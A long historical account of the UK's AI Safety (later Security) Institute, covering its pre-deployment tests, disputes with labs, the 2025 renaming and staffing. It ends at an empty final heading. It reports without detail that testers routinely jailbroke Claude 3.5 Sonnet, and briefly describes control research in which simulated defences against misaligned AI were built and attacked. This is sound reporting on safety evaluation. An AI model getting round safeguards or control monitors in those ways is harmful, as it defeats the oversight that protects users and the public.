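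A jailbroken model might still be harmless if the attack also made its answers less accurate. To check this, the testers used the same attacks with harmless questions on similar subjects, and the answers stayed about as accurate as before. This evidence is indirect, because a model could conceivably behave differently on a dangerous question, but the alternative was to publish correct answers to questions about weapons.

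Anybody with an account could have attempted much of this work, because the models were public and the attacks used only the ordinary programming interface. AISI contributed the private questions, the experts and the staff time. It sent each developer the detailed findings on its own model, but the published results identified models only by colour, so customers could not tell which product had answered more than a quarter of the harmful questions without any attack.

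### The dispute over early access

The companies were the first to complain about early testing. According to *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024), the Financial Times reported in February 2024 that they wanted AISI to speed up, and wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if AISI found a fault. Unnamed sources close to them pointed out that no law required the companies to change or delay a product because of the results.

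Hogarth replied on LinkedIn that companies had agreed to testing before release and that AISI was "putting that into practice". A government spokesperson said testing was already under way and that, if AISI found risks, the government would expect companies to "take any relevant action ahead of launching". Neither reply answered the companies' questions about timing, which were reasonable because a lab needs to know how long testing will take when it plans a launch.

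In April Politico reported that most of the companies it had looked at were not giving AISI early access to their models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared models with AISI before release, and only Google DeepMind had, according to a summary of the story in the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, one of the Taskforce's original partners. Anthropic had launched Claude 3, which the newsletter called the most powerful public language model, without giving AISI time to test it first.

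The companies did not deny it. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told Politico that pre-deployment testing was "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". A Meta spokesperson argued that an American company should have to follow only American rules. People at other labs worried about leaks of commercial secrets and delays to their launches.

The Center for AI Safety concluded in its newsletter that companies could not be trusted to keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum then asked whether the companies had made such a commitment in the first place. One suspected that Politico had misunderstood or garbled the story. Another thought the labs had probably made some kind of verbal agreement and broken its spirit, but had not violated any specific written commitment. The newsletter's writers revised their opening paragraph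 to set out the evidence more clearly.

The sceptics had a good point about Meta, which had made no promise in June 2023 and had joined only the vaguer Bletchley statement. OpenAI and Anthropic had made the June promise, so the criticism of them was fairer. Even well-informed observers disagreed about who had promised what. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies AI and society in London, listed Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic in *Safety first?* as the companies that had committed to early access.

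Hogarth's accounts leave some doubt about how much AISI had tested. In February he wrote that pre-deployment testing had begun "on models from leading AI companies". In May he mentioned "real engagement" from the companies but only one frontier model that AISI had tested before release, a test the Chancellor had already announced in the Budget. One tested model would fit Politico's claim that only Google DeepMind had cooperated, but AISI did not name the model or its developer, so it could have come from another company. If it was Google DeepMind's, the company's London headquarters may have made cooperation easier. Both new research directors had also worked with Google DeepMind, though there is no evidence that either arranged the access.

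The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee took up the matter on 28 May. It praised AISI's "impressive and growing" team, according to Research Professional News' *MPs express “major concern” that institute cannot access developers’ future AI models*. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reported that the committee also asked the next government to name any developer that had refused access in breach of the summit agreement. Publicity was one of the few ways ministers could put pressure on developers. Computer Weekly traced the committee's concern to the reports in Politico, so it was not an independent finding that access had failed.

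Anthropic changed its practice within about two months of Clark's remark. Before it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June, it gave the model to AISI, which completed its tests and shared the results with the American institute, according to ITPro's *Anthropic’s Claude 3.5 Sonnet AI model puts the firm on a collision course with OpenAI and Google*. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, speculated that AISI had received only the shallowest access, because Anthropic would have advertised anything deeper. It also warned that such testers might miss dangerous abilities that users would find later with more time and better methods. The two institutes acknowledged much the same point about time in their own reports that autumn.

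In Perrigo's 2024 TIME profile, *Geoffrey Irving*, Irving called the pressure on the companies "appropriate" and said it had persuaded many of them to cooperate. The British and American institutes had also agreed in April to test models jointly and to share access. Meta's spokesperson had objected to answering to a foreign government, but that objection would be harder to make if the American government took part in the test.

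### The joint tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The UK and US institutes published their first joint results on 19 November 2024. They had tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on 22 October. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes’ first 'joint' test results* (2024) put "joint" in quotation marks because each institute ran its own tests. The institutes worked together on methods and on interpreting the results, and gave Anthropic their initial findings before the launch. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* confirms the testing and adds that METR, the non-profit formerly known as ARC Evals, assessed the model separately.

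The main scores come from US AISI and UK AISI's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. It compares the upgraded model with the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o.

| Test | Institute | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 public hacking challenges | US | 32.5% | 35% |
| Hacking challenges at "apprentice" level | UK | 36% | 29% |
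| Improving a machine learning model | US | 57% | 48% |
| Software engineering tasks | UK | 66% | 64% |
| General reasoning tasks | UK | 47% | 35% |

The upgraded model was somewhat better than its rivals on most of these tests, but some of the gaps are tiny. In the American hacking test, the difference between 32.5 and 35 per cent is one challenge out of 40. According to the technical report on Sonnet by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), the testers had also tuned their agents to work particularly well with the two Sonnet models, so as not to underestimate a new model that might be dangerous. This makes the table a poor guide to which company had the better product.

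The American institute tested the model's knowledge of biology with LAB-Bench, a public set of multiple-choice questions about practical research. On its own, the model did significantly worse than human experts in nearly every category. With software tools for working with DNA and protein sequences, it beat the experts on questions about those sequences. A tester using only a chat window would have missed this. AISI ran its own biology tests but did not publish the findings.

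Both institutes got past the model's safeguards. The American institute succeeded in most cases with jailbreaks that were already public, and the British institute did so "routinely" with a mixture of public and private ones. They described this as normal for AI systems at the time and noted that a company may have other protections against misuse. Anthropic was entitled to release the model anyway, and it did. The institutes did not say whether the company had changed anything after hearing their findings.

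The second joint test covered OpenAI's o1, a model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI released it on 5 December 2024, and the institutes published their results on 18 December. On the same 40 public hacking challenges, o1 solved 18 when it had ten attempts at each, while the best comparison model solved 14. It was especially good at cryptography tasks, which earlier models had struggled with.

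o1 compared less favourably with other models on AISI's own set of 47 challenges, 32 of them private. It solved 79 per cent of the challenges at "technical non-expert" level, while the best comparison model solved 90 per cent. Both solved 46 per cent at apprentice level.

That last figure shows how much a score can depend on the testers. The comparison models in December were the upgraded Sonnet and the three models it had been compared with in November, when none of them scored above 36 per cent at apprentice level. The two challenge sets were the same size and had the same mix of public and private challenges, so they were probably identical. If so, one of these models gained at least ten points in a month without changing, most likely because the testers allowed more attempts or had improved their agents.

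OpenAI had also supplied an unfinished model. In the o1 report, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) wrote that the model lacked some of the protections planned for the public version and had trouble using tools and formatting its answers. Staff adjusted their prompts and added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, but warned that a better-optimised version might score higher on many of the tests. They did not report on the model's safeguards, and such a report would have had limited value while the protections were incomplete.

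The joint tests show that by the end of 2024 both OpenAI and Anthropic had given AISI access to an important model before release, so Politico's description from the spring dispute no longer applied to them. The tests don't show that Meta had done the same. The institutes described each period of access as "limited" without giving its length, and there was still no agreed minimum.

### Sixteen models and no safety certificates

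Ilott and Leung wrote in November 2024 that AISI had evaluated 16 models in its first year, and named OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among the companies that had worked with it. They did not say how many of the 16 AISI had seen before release, and the total presumably includes the five public models from April. The total is a better measure of testing capacity than Hogarth's count of years of experience, but a quick run of automated questions adds as much to it as a long examination by specialists.

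AISI insisted that its tests were not "government safety certificates" and that it never endorsed a model as safe. Its joint reports with its US counterpart carried similar disclaimers. This was partly for scientific reasons. The testers had checked for a few kinds of danger in a short time, on versions that could differ from those released to the public, and had spent far less on each task than it would have cost to hire a person to do it. Users would have months to find better prompts and new jailbreaks. A low score might therefore mean only that the testers had not yet found the right method.

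A high score doesn't prove that a model is dangerous either. If a model can answer questions about pathogens, the danger depends on who can use it, what else they need to cause harm, and how the company watches for misuse. AISI's testers could measure some of this with an uplift study, but much of it depended on factors other than the model.

There was also a practical reason for caution, though AISI did not give it. A company could have advertised a government certificate and pointed to it after an accident. AISI would then have shared the blame for a product it had seen briefly and could not have stopped.

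Ilott and Leung said the tests gave governments a basis for deciding "if, when and how to intervene". Outsiders could check only part of this evidence, because AISI kept sensitive results private. British ministers also still had no law that allowed them to hold back a dangerous model. Hersey (2024), in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year*, reported that AISI wanted to work with more companies and that legislation would make this easier. The government elected in July 2024 had promised such legislation.

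## The 2024 election and the 2025 change of name

Rishi Sunak called a general election for July 2024 and lost it to Keir Starmer's Labour Party. AISI was then eight months old. Sunak had created it as an ordinary directorate of DSIT, without an Act of Parliament, so the next Secretary of State could have closed it, merged it into a policy team, or ignored the previous government's funding promise.

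AISI was easier for Labour to keep because Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesman, thought Sunak was doing too little about AI. *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a history of British AI regulation by Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), reports that after Bletchley Kyle called Sunak an "inaction man" and demanded binding rules for the companies. The labs had also come to like AISI. The history quotes Jack Clark of Anthropic, who would once have expected a government testing body to go "extraordinarily wrong" but had found one that "moves as quickly as a tech startup". Praise from a company that AISI tests is not clear evidence that it tests well. But the labs' support meant the new ministers could keep AISI without upsetting companies they hoped would invest in Britain.

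### The law Labour promised

Labour's manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Kyle had already said in February 2024 that a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share their testing data, according to Bird & Bird's *Labour's plans for AI regulation in the King's speech*. Transformer, a publication that covers AI policy, reported the day after the election that he had also promised to put AISI on a statutory footing. These plans were much narrower than the European Union's AI Act.

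The King's Speech of 17 July, in which the monarch reads out the government's plans for new laws, contained no AI bill. It said only that the government would "seek to establish the appropriate legislation" for developers of the most powerful models, and it set no date. A named bill would have had a claim on parliamentary time that year. Euronews (2024) reported that many people had expected a bill like the EU's AI Act. Bird & Bird, a law firm, found nothing in the speech or its background notes about what the new requirements would be.

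Kyle, by then Secretary of State, gave some detail nine days later in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2024). The legislation would put AISI on a statutory footing and give it "a permanent remit". It would apply to a few developers, focus on "the AI systems of tomorrow and not today", and create no new rules for people who use AI. Kyle promised to consult on the proposals "shortly" but set no deadline for the legislation. Most of the statement was about growth. Kyle had asked Matt Clifford to write a plan by September for spreading AI through the economy.

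An Act would have made AISI harder to abolish. Depending on its wording, it could also have given AISI the power to demand models before release, or it could have only described the work AISI was already doing with the companies' consent.

Kyle's later remarks suggested that the government planned the more modest law. At a Financial Times conference in November 2024, he said the voluntary agreement on testing was "working, it's a good code", and that the bill would make such agreements legally binding. According to the newspaper's report, excerpted in Slashdot's *UK Will Legislate Against AI Risks in Next Year, Pledges Kyle*, the bill would also make AISI an arm's-length body with "the independence to act fully in the interests of British citizens". Such a body's managers make everyday decisions without a minister's approval, though ministers usually still control its budget and general aims.

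In December, Kyle assured lawmakers that companies would not face stricter testing conditions than they already did (Hersey, 2024, *UK's AI safety code won't be stricter when made law*). If ministers had written the existing arrangement into law unchanged, companies could no longer have withdrawn from it, but AISI would still have been unable to stop a model it thought dangerous.

In their review that November, Ilott and Leung called the plan a critical step towards giving AISI "the power and independence required" for its work, and said it would show developers how they should deal with AISI in the long term. The government seems to have had a more modest aim. In its reply to the Commons committee that had examined AI regulation before the election, it said the statutory footing was meant to strengthen AISI's "voluntary collaboration role" with developers, according to SCL's *UK government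 publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. The government also promised again to publish its consultation shortly.

Reports differed on when Kyle would present the bill. Tech Monitor wrote that he would do so in the current session of Parliament, which usually lasts about a year. The Financial Times reported that he would do so by the end of the current parliament, which can last five years. Two years after the election, Ritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* still urged the government to keep the manifesto promise.

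Ritchie and colleagues suggest that ministers may have feared losing foreign investment, especially from the United States. Kyle's comments support this. He said that some technology companies spent more on innovation than the whole British state, and that he had to approach them with "a sense of statecraft" that governments had previously kept for other countries. A minister who sees the labs that way will be reluctant to impose a law on them that few other governments have tried.

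### Computing, money and staff

Labour's largest cut was to computing. In August 2024 it shelved £1.3 billion of projects that the Conservatives had announced less than a year earlier, according to the BBC's *Government shelves £1.3bn UK tech and AI plans*. Of this, £800 million was for a supercomputer at the University of Edinburgh, which had already spent £31 million on a building for it. The other £500 million would have expanded the AI Research Resource, the national computing network on which AISI had been promised priority.

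The parties disagreed about whether the money had ever existed. DSIT said the Conservatives had promised it without putting it in the department's budget. Kyle told MPs in November that the Edinburgh project "did not exist in the first place", as Times Higher Education's *Kyle* (2024) reported. Andrew Griffith, his Conservative opponent, said officials had expected DSIT to underspend its budget that year. Both accounts could be true, since an underspend in one year does not pay for a machine that takes several years to build and run.

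City AM's *Government cancels £1.3bn in AI funding as spending cuts bite* reported that the £300 million already committed to the AI Research Resource would go ahead. That money covered the new machines in Bristol and Cambridge, so AISI kept its place on the network under construction but lost the prospect of a larger one. Kyle told the November conference that his own computing plans would be "funded, costed and delivered".

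None of these announcements included a new budget for AISI. Kyle told a Commons committee that autumn that the Chancellor had raised DSIT's research budget by 8.5 per cent in real terms, but that figure covered the whole department. Labour did keep one AISI programme that the Conservatives had announced in May, an £8.5 million fund for outside research on protecting society from AI risks. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* put the first round at £4 million.

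The leaders stayed too. In early 2025, the AI Security Institute's *AISI Team* page still listed Ian Hogarth as chair, Ollie Ilott as director, Jade Leung as chief technology officer, and Geoffrey Irving, Chris Summerfield and Yarin Gal as research directors. The main early departure was Nitarshan Rajkumar, DSIT's first frontier AI researcher, who left the civil service in August 2024. In a farewell message published by UKTN, he called the work "an honour and a privilege" and did not connect his departure with the change of government.

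Labour relied on much the same small circle as Sunak had. Ilott remained director until the summer of 2025, when DSIT promoted him to interim director general for AI. Adam Beaumont, formerly GCHQ's chief AI officer, replaced him, Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported. Leung became the Prime Minister's AI adviser in August and kept her post at AISI. Beaumont later returned to GCHQ, and Henry de Zoete, a government adviser who had helped establish AISI, became director in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

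### Kyle's speech in Munich

Technology Secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, in a speech at the Munich Security Conference, an annual meeting on defence and foreign policy. He said the new name matched "what most people would expect an Institute like this to be doing". According to the transcript, *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he spoke optimistically about growth for several minutes before turning to dangers. He then listed the institute's subjects as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the ways AI could undermine human control.

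He also announced a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing. Criminals were already using AI to impersonate people, he said, citing thieves who had stolen $25 million by faking bank officials on a live video call. The Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that finds child sexual abuse material online, had seen reports of AI-generated abuse images quadruple in a year. The government planned to outlaw tools made to produce these images, and the new team would look for ways to stop abusers from using AI at all.

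The criminal misuse team took AISI beyond frontier AI, the subject of its earlier tests, while ministers were describing its focus as clearer than ever. A model that helps a novice make a nerve agent would probably have to be very capable, so testers look for that danger in the newest systems. But a criminal can fake a voice or an image with a much smaller model that has been public for years.

AISI's defence and intelligence partners included three government bodies:

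- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, which belongs to the Ministry of Defence, would help assess whether models' scientific knowledge could serve military as well as civilian purposes.
- The National Cyber Security Centre would contribute its knowledge of cyberattacks.
- The Laboratory for AI Security Research would work with AISI on security more generally.

Some of this cooperation already existed. The Taskforce had put the head of GCHQ on its advisory board in 2023, and Kyle (2025) wrote to Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, on 24 February that AISI would "continue to work closely" with partners across government. The main change was that ministers now presented these relationships as central to AISI's identity.

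Kyle said he had instructed AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He had mentioned DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had surprised the industry that winter. Britain would share the results with allies but not with the public. He reassured companies that testing was "not a barrier to market access", which was legally accurate but a softer message than when he had demanded binding rules in opposition.

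He said AISI's staff were "not looking into freedom of speech" and "not deciding what counts as bias or discrimination", and added that they were scientists and not politicians.

His department described the exclusion in several ways. The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said that AISI "will not focus" on bias or freedom of speech, which suggests a decision about the future. Ten days later, in a statement to Parliament titled *AI Security Institute*, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute's work "doesn't centre on" these subjects and that its priorities had not changed. A small research project on bias would fit the description in the statement but not the one in the speech. Researchers can also measure bias without deciding what counts as bias for society as a whole. For example, the Taskforce's Bletchley demonstration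 on social class left ministers to judge how much the difference mattered.

### The work before and after

Kyle promised in the press release that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". The founding paper by the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology describes the programme before the renaming, as does Ilott and Leung's review. Kyle's statements set out the official plan afterwards, and later accounts by ministers and Irving help to check it.

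| Subject | Plans and work, 2023 to 2024 | From 14 February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | A priority, with published tests | Kept, with defence scientists as named partners |
| Cyberattacks | A priority, with published tests | Kept, with more emphasis on national security |
| Safeguards | A priority, with published tests | Kept |
| Loss of human control | A priority | Kept |
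| Open models | Within AISI's scope | Kept, with more emphasis on models from any country |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse images | Not named as priorities | Added, with a new team |
| Persuasion and effects on democracy | Planned under social effects | Not named by Kyle, though research on large-scale social effects continued |
| Psychological harm and privacy | Planned under social effects | Not named by Kyle |
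| Bias and discrimination | Planned, with a demonstration at Bletchley | Excluded |
| Freedom of speech | Not listed | Excluded |

Kyle's promise was accurate for most of AISI's laboratory work, but not for its work on bias. Sunak's ministers had listed "biased outputs and reasoning" and "systemic discrimination" among the first things AISI would test, and had suggested that it might build tools to search training data for bias. Kyle removed this work from the plan, however little of it AISI had completed.

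There was some confusion at the time about whether AISI was still working on loss of control. Meyer's Fortune article *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (2025) said that AISI no longer seemed to be focusing on AI that escaped human direction. His reading was understandable, because the press release named weapons, cyberattacks and crime but not loss of control, and he first published the article before Kyle spoke in Munich. There, Kyle called the loss of control over advanced AI "catastrophic" and said it must be avoided "at all costs".

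Later evidence supports the speech. In December 2025 Narayan, the minister responsible for AISI, told Parliament that its role was to build evidence on the risk of losing control of AI (Narayan, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving described research on two parts of the problem, alignment and control. Control means limiting the damage an AI system can do even if its aims are bad. When AISI began its control research, no developer had such protections in place, so one group of researchers built simulated defences and another attacked them. Irving wrote in 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic had since started using control monitors.

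He also told potential recruits that AISI could research "large-scale societal impacts", so some work on social effects survived the renaming. But his phrase leaves out the smaller, everyday harms that the critics had in mind. For example, a bias that makes a chatbot give worse career advice to working-class users may affect many people without looking like a national emergency.

The new name does not fit AISI's original terminology very well. In the founding paper, "AI safety" meant preventing any kind of harm from AI, including social and economic harm, while "AI security" meant protecting AI systems from attack, theft and leaks. By those definitions, testing whether a chatbot will help make anthrax is safety work. Kyle was using "security" in the everyday sense of national security and protection from crime, which covers the anthrax test but not unfair career advice.

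### Why ministers changed the name

Hogarth presented the new name as a clearer description of existing work. "The Institute's focus from the start has been on security", he said in the press release. He had an interest in saying so, but the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that promotes the use of data and AI and was critical of AISI, also wrote that its focus had "always been primarily on extreme risks". The 2024 test results support them both. The researchers who spent that year on biology and hacking could have continued the same work under the new name.

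This explanation accounts less well for the timing. If the old name had been misleading since 2023, Kyle could have changed it when he took office in July 2024. Instead, he changed it in the same week as an international AI summit in Paris, where J.D. Vance, the American Vice President, said he had not come "to talk about AI safety". Britain and the United States had both declined to sign the summit's declaration. The British government cited concerns about global governance and national security. Meyer thought the renaming was part of a strategy of following President Trump, whose administration was hostile to diversity programmes and had just cancelled Joe Biden's order on AI risks.

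Axios, which learned of the new name before the announcement, also connected it with Washington's move away from safety. Kyle's decision to rule out work on freedom of speech supports that connection. AISI had not listed freedom of speech among its subjects, so he gained little at home by excluding it, but doing so would have reassured some American politicians who suspected that AI safety work was a cover for censorship.

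Neither Meyer nor Axios reported that American officials had asked for the change. Members of Congress had also begun moving away from the word "safety" before Trump returned to office. In 2024 a congressional committee passed a bipartisan bill to establish a Center for AI Advancement and Reliability. Kyle's warning about losing control of artificial general intelligence also suggests that he was not writing to please Vance. British ministers most likely adjusted their language to suit a new American government while keeping the tests they valued.

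The working relationship between the British and American institutes survived the British institute's change of name, which may have been meant to protect it. The Trump administration renamed its own body the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In a later agreement, the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the two governments promised to advance the partnership between the institutes and exchange staff. The partnership might also have survived under AISI's old name, but by then American officials had stopped calling their own body the AI Safety Institute.

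Similar reasoning suggests that the new name protected the team at home. British ministers wanted growth and investment, and "safety" had come to sound like caution about both. Few politicians will argue for cutting research on terrorism, hacking and child abuse. MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, quotes Brad Carson, president of the American campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, as saying "The title above the door may change, but the work needs to go on." The Center for Data Innovation wanted the government to turn AISI into an "AI Solutions Institute" that would help organisations adopt AI, and a less protected team might have faced such a change.

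Kyle never said he changed the name to protect the institute, though a minister with that aim would have had to keep quiet about it. Irving's account loosely fits the idea. He wrote that the room for governments to act on AI safety had seemed to shrink after he joined but had then "expanded enormously", by which time the team was still in place. The new name may also have influenced how AISI developed. Transformer wrote that choosing a director from GCHQ appeared to cement its focus on national security, and an institute with "safety" in its title might have looked for a director elsewhere.

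### The objections to the new remit

Researchers and campaigners who worked on social harms saw the announcement as a loss. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute said he was "deeply concerned", according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. He told Fortune that the government had promised to tackle a range of harms through AISI and that it was unclear who would do so now. Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, accused DSIT of downgrading its ethical standards, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a downgrade of ethics standards* (2025).

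Kyle answered Birtwistle's question in his letter to Onwurah, saying that other parts of DSIT would handle bias. They would do this through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supported the development of ways to reduce discrimination, and through work on AI assurance, which helps organisations check the systems they use. One reasonable argument for this division is that bias often depends on how an employer or a hospital uses a model, so a team that knows the setting may find more bias than a team that tests only the model. It also makes sense to concentrate AISI's scarce specialists on weapons and hacking, because testing for those risks requires secret information that few others can see.

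However, the programmes Kyle named did not replace what AISI could offer because neither, as he described them, would examine a frontier model before its release. AISI had the access and the engineers to do that. If a model gives worse advice to some groups in every setting, finding the problem once before release takes less work than leaving each hospital and employer to find it. AISI had published little on bias, so it mostly gave up future work, but Sunak's ministers had promised that work to people who already thought the Taskforce cared too little about bias.

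The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation often critical of the industry, objected on different grounds. Its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, had led the security firm Trail of Bits' work with the Taskforce in 2023. She worried that AISI's partnership with defence scientists meant the government was preparing to use frontier AI in defence. Such models can have security flaws, and an enemy may be able to extract sensitive training data from them. She warned that "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" could clear these systems for use before they were ready.

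Kyle had spoken of assessing what models could do in the wrong hands, which is a different task from approving them for the armed forces, and AISI had always refused to certify a model as safe. Khlaaf warned about what officials might do with AISI's results. A defence buyer could easily treat AISI's testing of a model as approval. Khlaaf also argued that safety evaluations "must be insulated from industry partnerships", and ministers had announced such a partnership on the same day.

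### The agreement with Anthropic

Kyle and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed an agreement on 13 February, and the government announced it in the same press release as the new name. Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides would explore using AI to help people find government information and services online. They also intended to look at scientific research, support for start-ups, the supply chain for advanced AI, and Anthropic's data on how people use its models at work. The agreement was voluntary and not legally binding, and it did not commit the government to buying anything.

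One paragraph of the document, about AISI, said that DSIT and Anthropic would continue their research on the abilities and security risks of AI systems and reduce those risks "to enable the significant AI opportunities". The same document covered both the department's testing relationship with Anthropic and its hopes for the company's products. Hogarth had given up his Anthropic shares when he became chair. The department now had its own reasons to want the company to do well, although nobody there stood to profit personally.

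This could affect testing without anyone giving an improper order. Suppose AISI found a serious fault in a Claude model shortly before DSIT launched a public service that used it. Publishing the result would embarrass the Secretary of State, who was responsible for both AISI and the service. Officials might delay the report or soften its language, and outsiders would struggle to notice because AISI kept many results private. AISI already depended on Anthropic for access to unreleased models.

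AISI had some protections. DSIT's new Sovereign AI unit, not AISI, had arranged the agreement, and the government said it wanted similar deals with other companies, which would make it less dependent on one. A department planning to offer the public a chatbot also has good reason to want honest tests of it. AISI had reported in November 2024 that it could routinely get past the safeguards of Anthropic's latest model, and the company signed anyway. The day after the signing, Kyle told the Munich audience that every model AISI had tested was vulnerable to such attacks. None of the critics produced evidence that AISI had altered or withheld a result to please Anthropic.

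DSIT later chose Anthropic to help build and test an assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, beginning with advice for people looking for work. The company said the project built on the February agreement. An arm's-length AISI would have had some distance from the officials running such projects, but the promised bill had not appeared. In August 2025 DSIT instead gave Ilott a new post in which he was responsible for both AI opportunities and the AI Security Institute, according to its *Interim Director General, Artificial Intelligence*.

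## Staff, pay and money since the change of name

AISI had roughly 100 employees in May 2026, according to the New York Times report in The Indian Express. They came from the intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. Two years earlier Hogarth had counted just over 30 researchers, so the staff had perhaps tripled.

That number is uncertain because another account gives a much larger one. Brigit Goebelbecker, AISI's strategy principal, left that autumn to run the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that works on cooperation involving AI systems. The foundation wrote in *CAIF Appoints First CEO* that AISI had grown "from dozens to hundreds of staff" during her two years there. "Hundreds" should mean at least 200. The newspaper may have counted only researchers, as Hogarth usually did, while the charity included the policy and operational teams that Goebelbecker worked with.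 The charity may also have used "hundreds" loosely to praise its new chief executive. AISI calls itself the world's largest government team for AI safety and security research, which could be true with either number.

### Pay and the "tour of duty"

The highest salary in AISI's first adverts, in late 2023, was £135,000. By May 2026 the maximum for staff below the senior leaders was £145,000 (about $195,000), 7 per cent more. The New York Times reported that many staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies. Someone who gave up $2 million a year for a £145,000 salary at AISI would take a pay cut of more than 90 per cent.

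Some of them called the job a "tour of duty", a military term for a posting with a known end. A loss of that size is easier to accept for two years than for a career, and by August 2024 DSIT was offering contracts of 12 to 24 months, which suited people who saw the job that way. AISI could also give young researchers a lot of responsibility. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old head of the red team, went there after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco.

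If AISI had a staff of 100 who stayed for two years on average, it would have to replace about 50 of them every year to remain the same size. If they stayed for 18 months, it would have to replace about 67. New staff need time to learn the tests, and those who leave take with them what they knew about how particular models and companies behave. But people who have just come from a university or a lab know recent methods, which is useful in a field where knowledge goes out of date quickly. There is little public evidence on how long AISI's researchers stay, so it is hard to say whether the turnover has been damaging.

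### Who has stayed

| Name | Role in 2023 or 2024 | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair | Still chair in May 2026 |
| Ollie Ilott | Director | Interim director general for AI at DSIT from August 2025 |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer | Vice-chair from the end of September 2026 |
| Nate Burnikell | Head of safety in the Taskforce | Chief strategy officer from August 2026 |
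| Geoffrey Irving | Research director | Still at AISI in 2026 |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director | Worked on an AISI report of December 2025 |
| Yarin Gal | Research director | Still listed as research director in early 2025 |
| David Krueger | Temporary research role | Returned to academia in early 2024 |
| Nitarshan Rajkumar | Adviser to the Secretary of State | Left the civil service in August 2024 |

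The research leadership was fairly stable. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* lists both Irving and Summerfield as contributors, nearly two years after Hogarth announced their appointments. Irving was still recruiting for the institute in 2026.

The directors changed more often. Adam Beaumont of GCHQ replaced Ilott as interim director in 2025 and still held the post the following May. He had led an AI research laboratory and handled crises during major terrorist incidents, according to his official biography, *Interim Director*. He told Transformer that he wanted AISI to become "a lasting authority on AI security".

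Henry de Zoete, who became director in August 2026, had a more political background. The Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete* records that he was Sunak's adviser on AI until July 2024, led the British work on the Bletchley summit and the founding of the institute, and helped lead the negotiations for the Seoul summit. Trendall (2026), in *Ex-Sunak adviser appointed to DSIT civil service role*, reports that he had earlier advised the Conservative minister Michael Gove and been digital director of Vote Leave, the campaign to take Britain out of the European Union, and that the Labour government gave him a part-time post in March 2026. UKTN reported that he had also founded Look After My Bills, which went through the American start-up programme Y Combinator.

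A Labour government had therefore handed AISI to de Zoete, who had spent years working for Labour's opponents. This suggests that ministers did not see AISI as a Conservative project, and that they thought few people could run it, since they went back to one of its founders. De Zoete is an entrepreneur and adviser, not a researcher, and he joined with Burnikell, who had set AISI's research strategy and led its technical teams. Burnikell's official biography, *Nate Burnikell*, also lists earlier work on the government's COVID-19 and Ukraine taskforces. By November the two were writing jointly as AISI's directors (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*).

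Leung's departure as chief technology officer was probably the biggest loss on the technical side, although she had already been dividing her time between AISI and another job for a year. When Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, made her his AI adviser in August 2025, she agreed to split her time between Downing Street and AISI, according to *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister’s AI adviser* (2025). This gave AISI direct access to the Prime Minister but left it with only half of her time. She gave up both posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as vice-chair and as security adviser to Patrick Vallance's new AI taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford. Ministers promised to appoint a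 new adviser to the Prime Minister but did not mention a new chief technology officer.

Between July and September 2026, AISI changed its department, its director and its chief technology officer, and there was at least one sign of strain. Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained to de Zoete on 7 September that his committee of MPs had asked to meet AISI in July and had waited almost two months for an answer. AISI had then proposed a date when Parliament was in recess for the party conferences. Byrne wrote that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament". De Zoete had only recently arrived and the request was made before he started, so the delay may have been due more to the upheaval than to him. MPs were still left without evidence they needed for an inquiry into AI and jobs.

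### Moves to the labs

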